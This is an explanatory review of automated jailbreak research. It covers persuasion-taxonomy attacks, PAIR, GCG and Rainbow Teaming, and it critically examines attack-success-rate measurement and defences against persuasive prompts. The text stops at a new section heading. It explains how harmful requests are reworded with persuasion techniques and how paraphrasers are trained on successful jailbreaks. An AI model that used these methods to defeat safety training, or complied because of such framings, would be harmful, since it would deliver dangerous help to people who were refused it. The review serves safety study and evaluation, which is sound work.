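# Jailbreak generation guided by taxonomies of persuasion techniques and attack styles

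## What is a taxonomy-guided jailbreak attacker?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, usually by changing only the request's wording or framing. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which GPT-4 refused a set of harmful requests but engaged with them after researchers translated them into a language that is rare in training data. A tactic is a way of rewording or framing a request, such as translation, role play or an appeal to authority.

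Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. AI companies long relied on people for this work. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that people alone cannot explore the full range of unusual situations a widely used model will face, and many research groups have since built programs that write the attacks themselves. These programs need to succeed often. Their attacks also need to vary, because developers use the successful ones in safety training, and a model learns little from many versions of the same trick.

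A taxonomy-guided jailbreak attacker is a program that bases its jailbreak attempts on a taxonomy, an organised list that people drew up in advance. The list may contain persuasion techniques from social science, or attack styles such as role play and deliberate misspelling.

### The loop of attacker, target and judge

In nearly all these systems, an attacker model writes a prompt, a target model answers it, and a judge, which may be another language model or a smaller classifier, scores the answer. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version of this loop, called PAIR.

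Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has been told never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The attacker model is given the goal of learning how a particular novel ends, and it writes a first prompt. The target replies. The judge reads the prompt and the reply, then returns 1 if the reply reveals the ending and 0 if it doesn't. After a 0, the program sends the prompt, reply and score back to the attacker model, which uses the whole history to write a new prompt. The target, however, receives each prompt in a new conversation. PAIR ran this loop in thirty separate streams per request, with at most three rounds in each, for a maximum of ninety queries. It jailbroke Vicuna, a small open model, on 88% of 100 test requests, GPT-4 on 48% and Claude 2 on none. These models are now several generations old.

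*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the same task as a search. Given a harmful goal G, the attacker must find a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where P may be any sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) of any length. Tactics are not part of this definition, but a list of them is one way to narrow the unlimited space of possible prompts to a set that a program can search.

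An attack's measured success depends heavily on the judge. To compare judges, JailbreakBench used 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, labelled by three experts, and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. A rule that looks for stock refusal phrases agreed with the human labels 56% of the time. Llama Guard, a purpose-built safety classifier, missed 61% of the responses that the experts had called jailbreaks, while the general-purpose model Llama-3-70B, with a suitable prompt, reached 91% agreement. These errors matter more when an attacker keeps revising its prompt until the judge returns a 1 than in a one-off test, because the attacker will also find prompts whose responses the judge wrongly marks as jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues warn of this problem in studies that score an attack with the same metric it optimised.

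### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), a percentage whose denominator differs from study to study. In the bookshop example, suppose the attacker tries to get the endings of 50 novels, using ten prompts for each, or 500 in all. If 25 prompts draw out an ending, and they cover 20 different novels, the ASR is 5% counted by prompt and 40% counted by novel. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of test cases that elicit the behaviour, which corresponds to the 5%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that jailbreak studies commonly report the share of goals met, which corresponds to the 40%, although the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks.

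Both figures are valid, but only the share of goals rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, that probability is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 400, even though the attack itself is no better.

Real attacks can have a higher or lower ASR than the formula predicts. It may be higher if the attacker revises its prompts and improves its chances over successive attempts. It can be lower if some requests succeed more often than others. For example, if one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other ninety-nine never do, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, and the ASR is still 1% after 400 attempts at each request.

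The effect has distorted published comparisons. In one examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, a method that varies the target's sampling settings scored 89% against a rival's 31%, but it had 392 responses per request to choose from and the rival had one. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to the model Llama 2 fifty times each, at a setting that makes its output highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests reached 88% on that model, under a different judge. Some of the requests were mild enough that answering them broke no sensible policy, which inflates both numbers. So a method that reports its best result out of many attempts should at least beat repeating the unaltered request.

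The choice of judge can change a result just as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. Translation into rare languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that the response contained no refusal phrases, and in 2.7% when a language model assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. Many responses had only translated the request back into English. Persuasion prompts scored 52.7% with the language-model judge, the highest of the eight attacks, and 6.7% with a trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically significant, and disagreement between judges does not show which of them is wrong. But with gaps this large, a ranking based on one judge means little. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is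 Not Enough* (2026) adds that a single attack method has many variants, so one ASR is incomplete without the spread of results across them.

Two taxonomy-guided attackers have similar reported attack success rates (ASRs), but the rates measure different things, so they don't show that the attacks are equally strong. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an ASR above 92% in ten trials with persuasion techniques. This rate is measured over requests, each of which had repeated chances to succeed. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) reports about 92% against two Llama models. This rate is the share of working prompts in a final collection of 100, after 2,000 rounds in which the program kept the stronger prompts and discarded the weaker ones.

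### Searching over tokens and searching over tactics

Some automated attackers don't use tactics. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which leaves the request unchanged, appends a string of tokens and swaps those tokens one at a time, using the target's gradients to make an agreeing reply more likely. The search needs access to the weights of the model it runs on. In the PAIR comparison it took about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR was limited to ninety. The strings it produces are mostly gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can catch, though some also work on other models. A search over tactics instead tries different ways of asking. It needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies, and it produces text that a person can read and label with a name such as "false authority".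 The token search, however, isn't limited by human ideas of what an attack looks like.

### A taxonomy as instruction and as grid

A program can use a taxonomy to choose what the attacker model writes next. In the bookshop case, it would request a prompt that asks for the ending with an appeal to authority, then one that uses flattery, and so on down the list. Zeng and colleagues do this with 40 techniques, each with a name, a definition and an everyday example (for "logical appeal", a reasoned plea to give up smoking). A language model rewords the harmful request using one of these techniques, and they call the result a persuasive adversarial prompt. Other systems give the attacker model several tactics at once. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a program that draws them at random from a large pool, and Zymet and colleagues replace the random draw with a small neural network that learns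 during the attack which combinations tend to work on the target.

There is no sharp line between these systems and attackers that make up their own tactics. PAIR lets its attacker model revise its prompts freely, but starts it with one of three sets of instructions, based on logical appeal, authority endorsement and role play. The first two labels also appear among Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques.

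A taxonomy can also serve as a grid that records what the search has found. Each cell holds the best prompt so far for one combination of labels, and a weak or empty cell shows where to search next. Samvelyan and colleagues use a grid of ten risk categories (the kinds of harm a request concerns) by ten attack styles. Their program picks a cell and has a language model rewrite an existing prompt to fit that cell's two labels, so the labels still act as instructions. It keeps the new prompt if the judge prefers its result. The grid also allows a measure of coverage, which is the share of cells with at least one successful attack. Coverage of 100% means that every listed combination has produced a success, but it doesn't measure combinations outside the list.

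### Where the lists come from

Lists of harms mostly come from safety policies, while lists of tactics have different origins. Zeng and colleagues took 14 risk categories from OpenAI's usage policies, and Samvelyan and colleagues extended the categories of the Llama Guard classifier. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guarding the Guardrails* that many deployed safety filters are based on lists of harms, which describe the unsafe content but not how a prompt steers a model towards it.

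Three benchmarks supply most of the harmful requests researchers use to compare attacks. Each specifies what the attacker asks for and lets the attacker choose how to ask. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, which its team wrote by hand from a summary of the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. JailbreakBench contains 100 behaviours in ten categories, nearly half of them from earlier datasets including AdvBench and HarmBench. It pairs each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic to detect models that refuse too much.

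Researchers have drawn their tactics from more varied sources. Zeng and colleagues compiled their 40 techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, among other fields, so their list describes how people influence one another. Samvelyan and colleagues chose their attack styles in advance and wrote example prompts for each by hand. Giarrusso and colleagues merged earlier classifications and refined the result using 1,364 conversations from a challenge in which 48 master's students attacked an Italian model. Persuasion is one of their seven families of tactics, and within it they condense Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques, with some additions from other work, into six categories. The number of entries in a taxonomy thus depends heavily on how finely its makers divide the tactics, and a longer list doesn't necessarily cover more of them.

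The largest list comes from real users, who had not been asked to attack anything. *WildTeaming at Scale* searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for attempts to get round safety training. The researchers identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 prompts, then had GPT-4 label the rest. The 16,854 prompts contained about 105,000 mentions of tactics, which the researchers grouped into about 5,700 clusters. The same procedure found 118 clusters in 398 persuasive adversarial prompts and 162 in 400 prompts from PAIR. The comparison favours the users because their sample was about forty times larger, and more prompts will turn up more clusters. Still, the users' prompts included tactics that the researchers had not seen documented before, such as wrapping a harmful request in humour.

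Even this list contains only what people had already tried when it was compiled. Zymet and colleagues consider this an advantage for a safety team, which wants to be able to check that its system has searched for every documented weakness. They grant that automated attackers that develop their own strategies may discover undocumented ones, but add that such attackers have so far tended to settle on a narrow range of successes or to find only a few dozen new tactics over many trials.

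## How are persuasion techniques turned into jailbreak prompts?

Zeng and colleagues took their tactics from research on how people influence one another, most of it written before there were chatbots. They released the work in January 2024 and tested models from 2023, so their success rates are out of date. The method is still worth studying because later systems borrowed from it and because it shows where an automated attack uses a list from social science.

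The researchers started from the "grandma exploit", a trick shared by a Reddit user that uses an emotional appeal to get a chatbot to comply. In their view, earlier attacks treated a language model either as an algorithm that reacts to odd strings, as GCG does, or as an instruction follower that will accept a role or an imaginary setting. Neither approach covered the ordinary persuasion that millions of untrained users already practise on each other.

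### The 40 techniques

Each entry in the taxonomy has a definition and an example about getting someone to stop smoking. The taxonomy defines "logical appeal" as using logic or reasoning to influence people, not necessarily with much information. That qualification presumably separates it from the neighbouring entry, "evidence-based persuasion". The example for "logical appeal" is an argument that smoking raises the risk of disease, that each cigarette takes 11 minutes off a life, and that quitting reverses some of the damage.

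Zeng and colleagues classify 31 of the techniques as ethical and nine as unethical, depending on whether the person being persuaded ends up worse off. The ethical ones include expert endorsement, compliments, time pressure and social proof (pointing out that other people do the same). The unethical ones include threats, false promises, rumours and exploiting a weakness. The techniques are also grouped into broader strategies, such as credibility-based or scarcity-based persuasion. The preprint gives 13 strategies in its text and 15 in its table, but this doesn't affect the experiments because the attack uses only the individual techniques.

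An appendix cites at least one of 20 published works for every technique, but the support is uneven. A 2004 review of social influence by Robert Cialdini and Noah Goldstein supports 13 of the 40 techniques, while three of the unethical ones rely solely on a 2007 review of persuasion and coercion. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) categorizes persuasion differently, proposing seven strategies and 42 techniques.

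Some techniques are poorly suited to a single jailbreak prompt. "Foot in the door" means making a small request first and a larger one later. "Reciprocity", as this list defines it, means adapting to the other person's way of speaking. Both depend on several turns of conversation, but the experiments sent one message at a time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A low score for such a technique is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform in a real conversation.

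### From a technique to a prompt

In the earlier example, a bookshop chatbot must not reveal how a detective novel ends. A user could simply ask for the ending. Each persuasion technique keeps that request but adds a different reason to grant it. Using logical appeal, the user might argue that someone who knows the ending can judge whether the book would suit an anxious relative. Using "non-expert testimonial", the user might mention a friend who enjoyed the book more because they knew how it ended.

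The easiest way to produce a persuasive version of a request is to show a language model the taxonomy entry and ask for a rewording. The team found this unreliable with GPT-4 because its safety training interfered. In one case, GPT-4 turned a request about self-harm into a harmless question about healthier ways of coping. The team therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5, or trained it further, on examples that each contained a plain request, the name of a technique and a finished rewording. Between 100 and 230 examples were enough for it to reword requests dependably.

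This training data does not include the definitions or the smoking examples. GPT-4 used them to write the first set of rewordings, but the fine-tuned paraphraser receives only a request and the name of a technique. The social science therefore influences the final prompts indirectly, through a few rewordings per technique. The only way to establish whether a prompt labelled "social proof" uses social proof is to inspect it.

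The program then sends the reworded request to the target and gives the reply to a judge, another copy of GPT-4. The judge scores the reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, assessing it against the original plain request. Only a 5 counts as a jailbreak, so a reply that helps a little counts as a refusal. In an earlier study that shared two authors with this one, the judge agreed fairly well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.792 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

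### The scan of GPT-3.5

The first experiment tried every technique on every risk category, with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as the target. GPT-4 wrote three requests for each of the 14 risk categories that the team drew from OpenAI's policies, 42 in total. The paraphraser produced 20 versions of each request with each of the 40 techniques, so the scan comprised 42 × 40 × 20 = 33,600 prompts. At this stage the paraphraser had been trained on 120 rewordings of a single weapons request, three per technique, so it had to generalise to all other requests.

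Zeng and colleagues report that 92.9% of the prompts applied the intended technique, based on a sample of 240 in which three annotators approved 223. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is somewhere between about 89% and 96%, which is good for such a small training set. But the sample contained only six prompts per technique, too few to show whether the paraphraser handled some techniques much worse than others. The annotators also looked for overlap with older tactics and found that 10% of the prompts asked the model to play a character, 8.75% were written as if by a particular character, and about 8% set up an imaginary world. Some overlap is natural because misrepresenting oneself involves pretending to be someone.

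GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests, but persuasive prompts produced top-scoring replies in all 14 categories. Requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded most often. Requests about hatred, harassment and violence succeeded less often, perhaps because developers had clearer definitions of toxic language to train against. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats worked poorly. Each success rate is the share of prompts that succeeded, so repeated attempts do not inflate it.

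The success of a technique also depended on the category of request. Logical appeal was very effective at eliciting prohibited legal advice but much less effective for political campaigning. Negative emotional appeal had the opposite pattern. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers cannot solve the problem by blocking a few techniques, because the most effective technique varies by category.

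That conclusion is plausible, but the scan's evidence for it is weaker than one might expect from 33,600 prompts. The 60 prompts for each combination of category and technique are variants of just three requests. If a technique always worked on one of the three and never on the others, the combination would score 33%, and a different choice of requests could have produced 0% or 67%. The averages for techniques are more reliable because each covers all 42 requests, but they still describe a single model. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* later found that models differ markedly in which persuasive strategies work on them.

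The meaning of "harmful" also varied between categories. OpenAI's policies at the time restricted tailored financial advice, so one published success is a list of well-known shares with a suggested percentage for each. Few people would consider that as harmful as help with a violent crime, but it received the same top score. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the replies would do harm in practice, since much of the information can be found with a web search.

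### Fifty requests and five models

The second experiment simulated someone who has learned which wordings work and keeps trying. The researchers fine-tuned a new paraphraser on 230 successful prompts from the scan, balanced across techniques and risk categories. They then attacked five models using a 50-request subset of AdvBench from which Chao and colleagues had removed near-duplicates.

For each request, the program tried the techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, and stopped as soon as the judge gave a score of 5. One pass through all 40 techniques counted as a trial. Unlike PAIR, the attack used the target's replies only to tell whether an attempt had failed.

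The table gives the share of the 50 requests on which each attack succeeded. The persuasion attack had three trials, for a total of up to 120 prompts per request. The researchers allowed PAIR the same number, in 40 streams of three rounds each. GCG used three separately optimised strings.

| Attack | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
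| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Two other token-search methods, ARCA and GBDA, achieved at most 2% on any model. Persuasion clearly beat PAIR on the first three models and tied with GCG on GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues suggest that GCG may have scored zero on GPT-4 because OpenAI took countermeasures after GCG became public.

The comparison with PAIR is less even than the matching budgets imply. The second paraphraser had learned from 230 successful prompts that the team selected from a scan of 33,600, and its budget does not include the prompts from that scan. The paper describes the attack as free of specialised optimisation, which is true only of the final stage. The earlier training should have helped most on GPT-3.5, the scan's target, although persuasion also beat PAIR by a wide margin on GPT-4 and Llama 2.

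The list had no successes against the two Claude models, one of which was labelled Claude 1 but was Claude Instant, a lighter version. An appendix shows one persuasive prompt that did work against Claude 1, so that model was not immune, and successes were probably too rare to appear in three trials. Zeng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the reason may be Anthropic's use of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements help to train another model.

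Another appendix suggests that a borrowed list of techniques can limit what an attacker finds. The team combined 50 requests with 77 handwritten jailbreak templates that used tactics from outside the persuasion taxonomy, mostly imaginary scenes. Of the resulting 3,850 prompts, 376 (about 10%) succeeded on Claude 2 and 16 succeeded on Claude 1. Claude 2 had withstood 6,000 persuasive prompts, so a safety team that relied only on the taxonomy's 40 techniques would have judged it far safer than it was.

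### The arithmetic of 400 prompts

The paper's best-known result is a success rate of "over 92%" in ten trials. Each trial can use all 40 techniques, so the attack can try up to 400 prompts per request. Within that limit, persuasive prompts jailbroke Llama 2 on 46 of the 50 requests (92%), GPT-3.5 on 47 (94%) and GPT-4 on 46 (92%).

Suppose, to begin with, that every prompt has the same chance p of success, independently of the rest. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^400, the chance of at least one success, equal to 0.92 gives

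p = 1 − 0.08^(1/400) ≈ 0.0063,

or about one prompt in 160. Taken alone, then, the headline figure is compatible with an attack whose prompts fail more than 99% of the time.

The three-trial results contradict that assumption. On GPT-4, a success rate of 88% within 120 prompts corresponds to a p of about 1.75%. At that rate, 400 prompts would jailbreak 99.9% of requests, in effect all fifty. But the additional 280 prompts per request raised GPT-4's total only from 44 to 46, leaving four requests that never succeeded. GPT-3.5 rose from 43 to 47. Most requests to these two models succeeded fairly early, while a few failed with nearly every prompt on the list. Llama 2's total rose more, from 34 to 46, so the larger budget accounts for much of its final figure.

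For the GPT models, the three-trial figures are therefore the better summary of the attack's strength. Yet even these figures count a request that succeeded on the first prompt the same as one that succeeded only on the 120th. The comparison also doesn't include plain requests sent 120 times each, so it cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of repeated attempts.

A large budget also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly gave a 5 to one in 200 harmless replies, at random, then 400 prompts would produce a false jailbreak for about 87% of requests. The judge evidently does not mistake refusals for jailbreaks, though. No attack on the two Claude models succeeded in three trials, so it must have scored 12,000 replies (120 to each of 50 requests on each model) without giving a 5. Replies that discuss the subject at length without giving anything dangerous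 are harder to judge, and the other three models probably produced more of those.

Sending 400 prompts is harder for a person than for a program. A person would have to open 400 conversations about the same forbidden subject, which would take patience and might attract the provider's attention. A program could do this easily, and with far fewer queries than GCG needs. Zeng and colleagues meant the procedure to represent an average bad actor with limited time, who would more plausibly send the first 40 prompts than all 400.

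### Defences against persuasive prompts

Zeng and colleagues next used the prompts from the second experiment to test seven existing defences that leave the target model unchanged. They left out the Claude models, which had already resisted. They also left out filters that reject improbable text, because persuasive prompts read like normal prose.

Two of the defences alter the incoming prompt. One has ChatGPT rephrase it, and the other retokenises it, breaking its words into unusual fragments. Rephrasing was the most effective defence on GPT-4, where it cut the success rate from 92% to 60%. The other five are designed to detect attacks. Four of them make small random changes to the prompt and check whether the response changes, and these never reduced the success rate by more than 18 percentage points on any model. This is unsurprising because they exploit the fragility of strings like GCG's,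 which a few altered characters can make ineffective, while an argument keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors.

The paper stresses that the 60% success rate left after rephrasing exceeds the 54% that PAIR, the best rival attack, achieved on GPT-4 with no defence. But the comparison favours persuasion, because the 60% comes from ten trials and the 54% from a budget equal to three trials.

The researchers then designed three defences of their own. The first adds an instruction telling the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The second uses GPT-4 to reduce each incoming prompt to its core question before it reaches the target model. The third does the same with a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. In the bookshop example, a summariser would remove the anxious relative and pass on only the request for the ending, which the chatbot already refuses.

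The next table shows how often persuasion still succeeded within ten trials. The last column gives GPT-4's score with each defence in place on MT-bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of ten.

| Defence | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MT-bench, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rephrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenising | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
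| Instruction to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The fine-tuned summariser cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but it was trained on prompts that a real defender would not have. Half of its 100 training examples came from the same 230 successful prompts used to train the attacker's paraphraser. The other half were harmless instructions, included so that it would not find bad intent in every prompt. The 2% is therefore a best case. However, the handwritten templates that had worked on Claude 2 were not in its training data, and the summariser still blocked all of them, along with more than 20,000 variations.

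The summariser makes responses much less helpful because it discards many of the details that people want the answer to reflect. It lowered Claude 2's MT-bench score from 8.10 to 6.03. The added instruction is a better trade-off. It lowered GPT-4's score by only 0.12 points and reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 to 12%, although the attack still succeeded on 38% of requests to GPT-4.

These defences also worked against attacks that do not look like persuasion. The instruction to resist persuasion reduced GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0%, and the fine-tuned summariser kept the success rates of both PAIR and GCG at 8% or less on every model. The researchers infer from this that jailbreaks in general may be a kind of persuasion, and that even GCG's gibberish may act as a persuasive message the model can understand.

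There are simpler explanations. A summariser removes whatever surrounds the core question, so it would discard a string of nonsense as readily as a flattering remark. An instruction that reminds the model of right and wrong could make it more cautious about every harmful request, persuasive or not. The instruction also changes the text around GCG's string, which may be enough to stop the string from working, since an optimiser tuned it token by token. To support the broader claim, the paper would need to compare the instruction about persuasion with one of the same length that urges caution without mentioning persuasion, which it does not do.

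### Are more capable models easier to persuade?

The paper suggests that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion than weaker ones, provided that their model family is susceptible at all. Its reasoning is that a more capable model understands an argument better and so responds to it more. In one passage of their project page, Zeng and colleagues state without hedging that more advanced models such as GPT-4 are more vulnerable, and they present this as a surprising finding.

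The direct evidence is the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. After three trials, the jailbreak success rate was 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50. After ten trials the order had reversed, with 92% for GPT-4 and 94% for GPT-3.5. The paper also reports that GPT-4 was jailbroken more often within the first trial. At most, these results show that GPT-4 took somewhat fewer trials to jailbreak.

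Llama 2, the third susceptible model, was the least capable and had the lowest rate after three trials. But it also came from a different company and had different safety training, so any of these differences could explain its score. The Claude models provide no support because the hypothesis covers only susceptible families. The remaining evidence comes from two models from one developer.

Some of the other results also suggest that GPT-4 is easier to jailbreak than GPT-3.5. PAIR, whose prompts are also readable text, jailbroke GPT-4 on 54% of requests and GPT-3.5 on 42%, a wider gap than persuasion produced. Four of the seven existing defences lowered the success rate less on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, two lowered it equally, and one lowered it more on GPT-4. The paraphraser had trained on prompts that jailbroke GPT-3.5, so one might have expected GPT-3.5 to do worse than it did.

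GPT-4 could also score higher than GPT-3.5 because of the scoring rule, without being easier to persuade. Only a reply with the maximum score counts as a jailbreak, and the judge reserves that score for replies with detailed harmful content. A more capable model will tend to write a fuller answer when it complies. Separating ease of persuasion from quality of answer would require counting how often each model agrees to help, however good its answer is.

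Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about the vulnerability before publication and kept the fine-tuned paraphraser private. In October 2024 they noted that the attack had become less effective since their disclosure, so they released the prompts more openly. They published no new success rates. However, in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that persuasion still raised compliance in three newer reasoning models.

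## Does persuasion work on newer models, and is persuasion the cause?

Since Zeng and colleagues published their attack, researchers have tried persuasion on many later models, including some on sale in August 2026, and it still raises success rates on most of them. Whether persuasion causes the increase is less clear, because adding an argument for a request nearly always changes the request itself, and most of these studies cannot separate the two effects.

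### The same techniques on open models

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested six techniques from the 40-technique taxonomy: logical appeal, authority endorsement, misrepresentation, anchoring (opening with a fact that affects how the rest is read), priming (building a context that invites cooperation) and confirmation bias (inviting the model to agree with a stated belief). GPT-5.1 reworded 300 harmful questions with each technique, and Google Translate translated the resulting 1,800 English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. The team sent each prompt once to each of five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the team counted a 4 or a 5 as a jailbreak, whereas Zeng and colleagues had counted only a 5.

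The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded, averaged over the six techniques.

| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi | Punjabi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 78% | 80% | 79% | 73% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75% | 82% | 75% | 64% | 74% |
| Sarvam-M (24B) | 69% | 75% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 72% | 69% | 71% | 65% | 69% |
| Llama-3-Nanda (10B) | 68% | 26% | 38% | 23% | 39% |

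Across the same five models, the English prompts succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 72% for Hindi and 59% for Punjabi. Hindi leads because of Llama-3-Nanda, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English. Without that model, Bengali comes first at 76%. Telling the models to reply in English raised the success rate of Punjabi prompts about illegal activity from 69% to 82%, so some of the apparent resistance probably came from the models' poor Punjabi rather than better safety training.

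Authority endorsement did best on average across the Indian languages (71%), and confirmation bias did worst (57%). In English, misrepresentation did best (74%). Authority endorsement had also come top in the 2024 scan of GPT-3.5, along with logical appeal. But five of the six techniques scored within six percentage points of one another, which is little variation for methods that supposedly work on people in different ways. Something the rewordings have in common, such as being less blunt than the original question, could produce the same pattern.

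An ASR of around 70% also overstates what the rewording achieved, because these models answered many harmful questions without it. The researchers also sent the plain questions to three of the models. Persuasion raised the ASR by 39 points on Qwen3, 32 on Gemma 3 and only 11 on Llama 3.1, so the plain questions must have succeeded about 39%, 42% and 58% of the time, respectively. The judge also slightly overcounted jailbreaks, labelling 73% of a sample of 400 replies as jailbreaks where people labelled 67%.

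A smaller test used only the questions about physical harm, on Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The average ASRs in the Indian languages were 47% and 46%, respectively. Both models date from 2024, so the study offers little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

Persuasive adversarial prompts also serve as a baseline in benchmarks of other attacks. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) ran four attacks against small open models, using 200 HarmBench requests, then sent 500 prompts from each attack to ten other models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The persuasive prompts had an average attack success rate of 69.9%, higher than three attacks that refine their prompts through search: TAP (52.4%), AutoDAN-Turbo (51.3%) and Adversarial Reasoning (48.6%). The rate for the plain HarmBench requests was 18.4%.

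This comparison measures how well finished prompts transfer to new models, which may favour persuasion. An attacker that revises its prompts against one model loses that advantage on another. Zeng and colleagues' method has no such advantage to lose, because it doesn't revise individual prompts in response to the target's replies. Results also depend on the judge, as Nguyen and colleagues' comparison showed for persuasion prompts, so the 69.9% can't be compared with figures from other benchmarks.

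### Matched prompts and Cialdini's principles

A cleaner test changes the social cue but keeps the request the same. Meincke and colleagues did this in a 2026 experiment on seven principles of influence from the work of Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. In the authority pair, for example, both prompts mention a famous scientist and a stranger, and differ only in which of them asks the question. In the pair for unity, or shared identity, the person asking is either a stranger or a sister.

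The experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, using requests for help making six regulated substances. It included 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

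The same group ran a simpler version a year earlier. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.3% with control prompts to 72.0% with persuasive ones. The table shows both experiments, with the control prompt's rate before each arrow and the persuasive prompt's rate after it.

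| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

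Newer models may well be more resistant to persuasion, and the private reasoning of the reasoning models sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. But the fall from a 39-point gain to a 16-point gain isn't clear evidence of progress in safety training, because the requests changed along with the models, and the choice of requests has a large effect. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs to the 2025 experiment, the gain on the same model, GPT-4o mini, fell to 28 points. For the 2026 study, they deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes but not always helped with in a pilot. That leaves room to detect an effect, but the 16 points may not apply to requests that a model refuses firmly.

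Commitment has the largest effect in 2026, but its control is the least well matched. In the published example, the control is the request alone, while the persuasive version is a longer conversation in which the model has already answered an easier question of the same kind. That earlier answer may act as a pattern for the model to continue, as well as a commitment. The average gain across the other six principles is about 12 points.

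GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in 1% of conversations with the control prompt for commitment and in 100% with the control prompt for liking, although the request was the same and neither prompt was meant to persuade. Some controls do contain a weak form of the principle (the one for reciprocity offers a smaller favour), but incidental wording evidently changed compliance as much as any principle did. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to rank the principles. The thousands of conversations per principle give a very precise estimate of a particular wording's effect, but they don't show how another wording of the same principle would do.

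### A human technique that reverses between models

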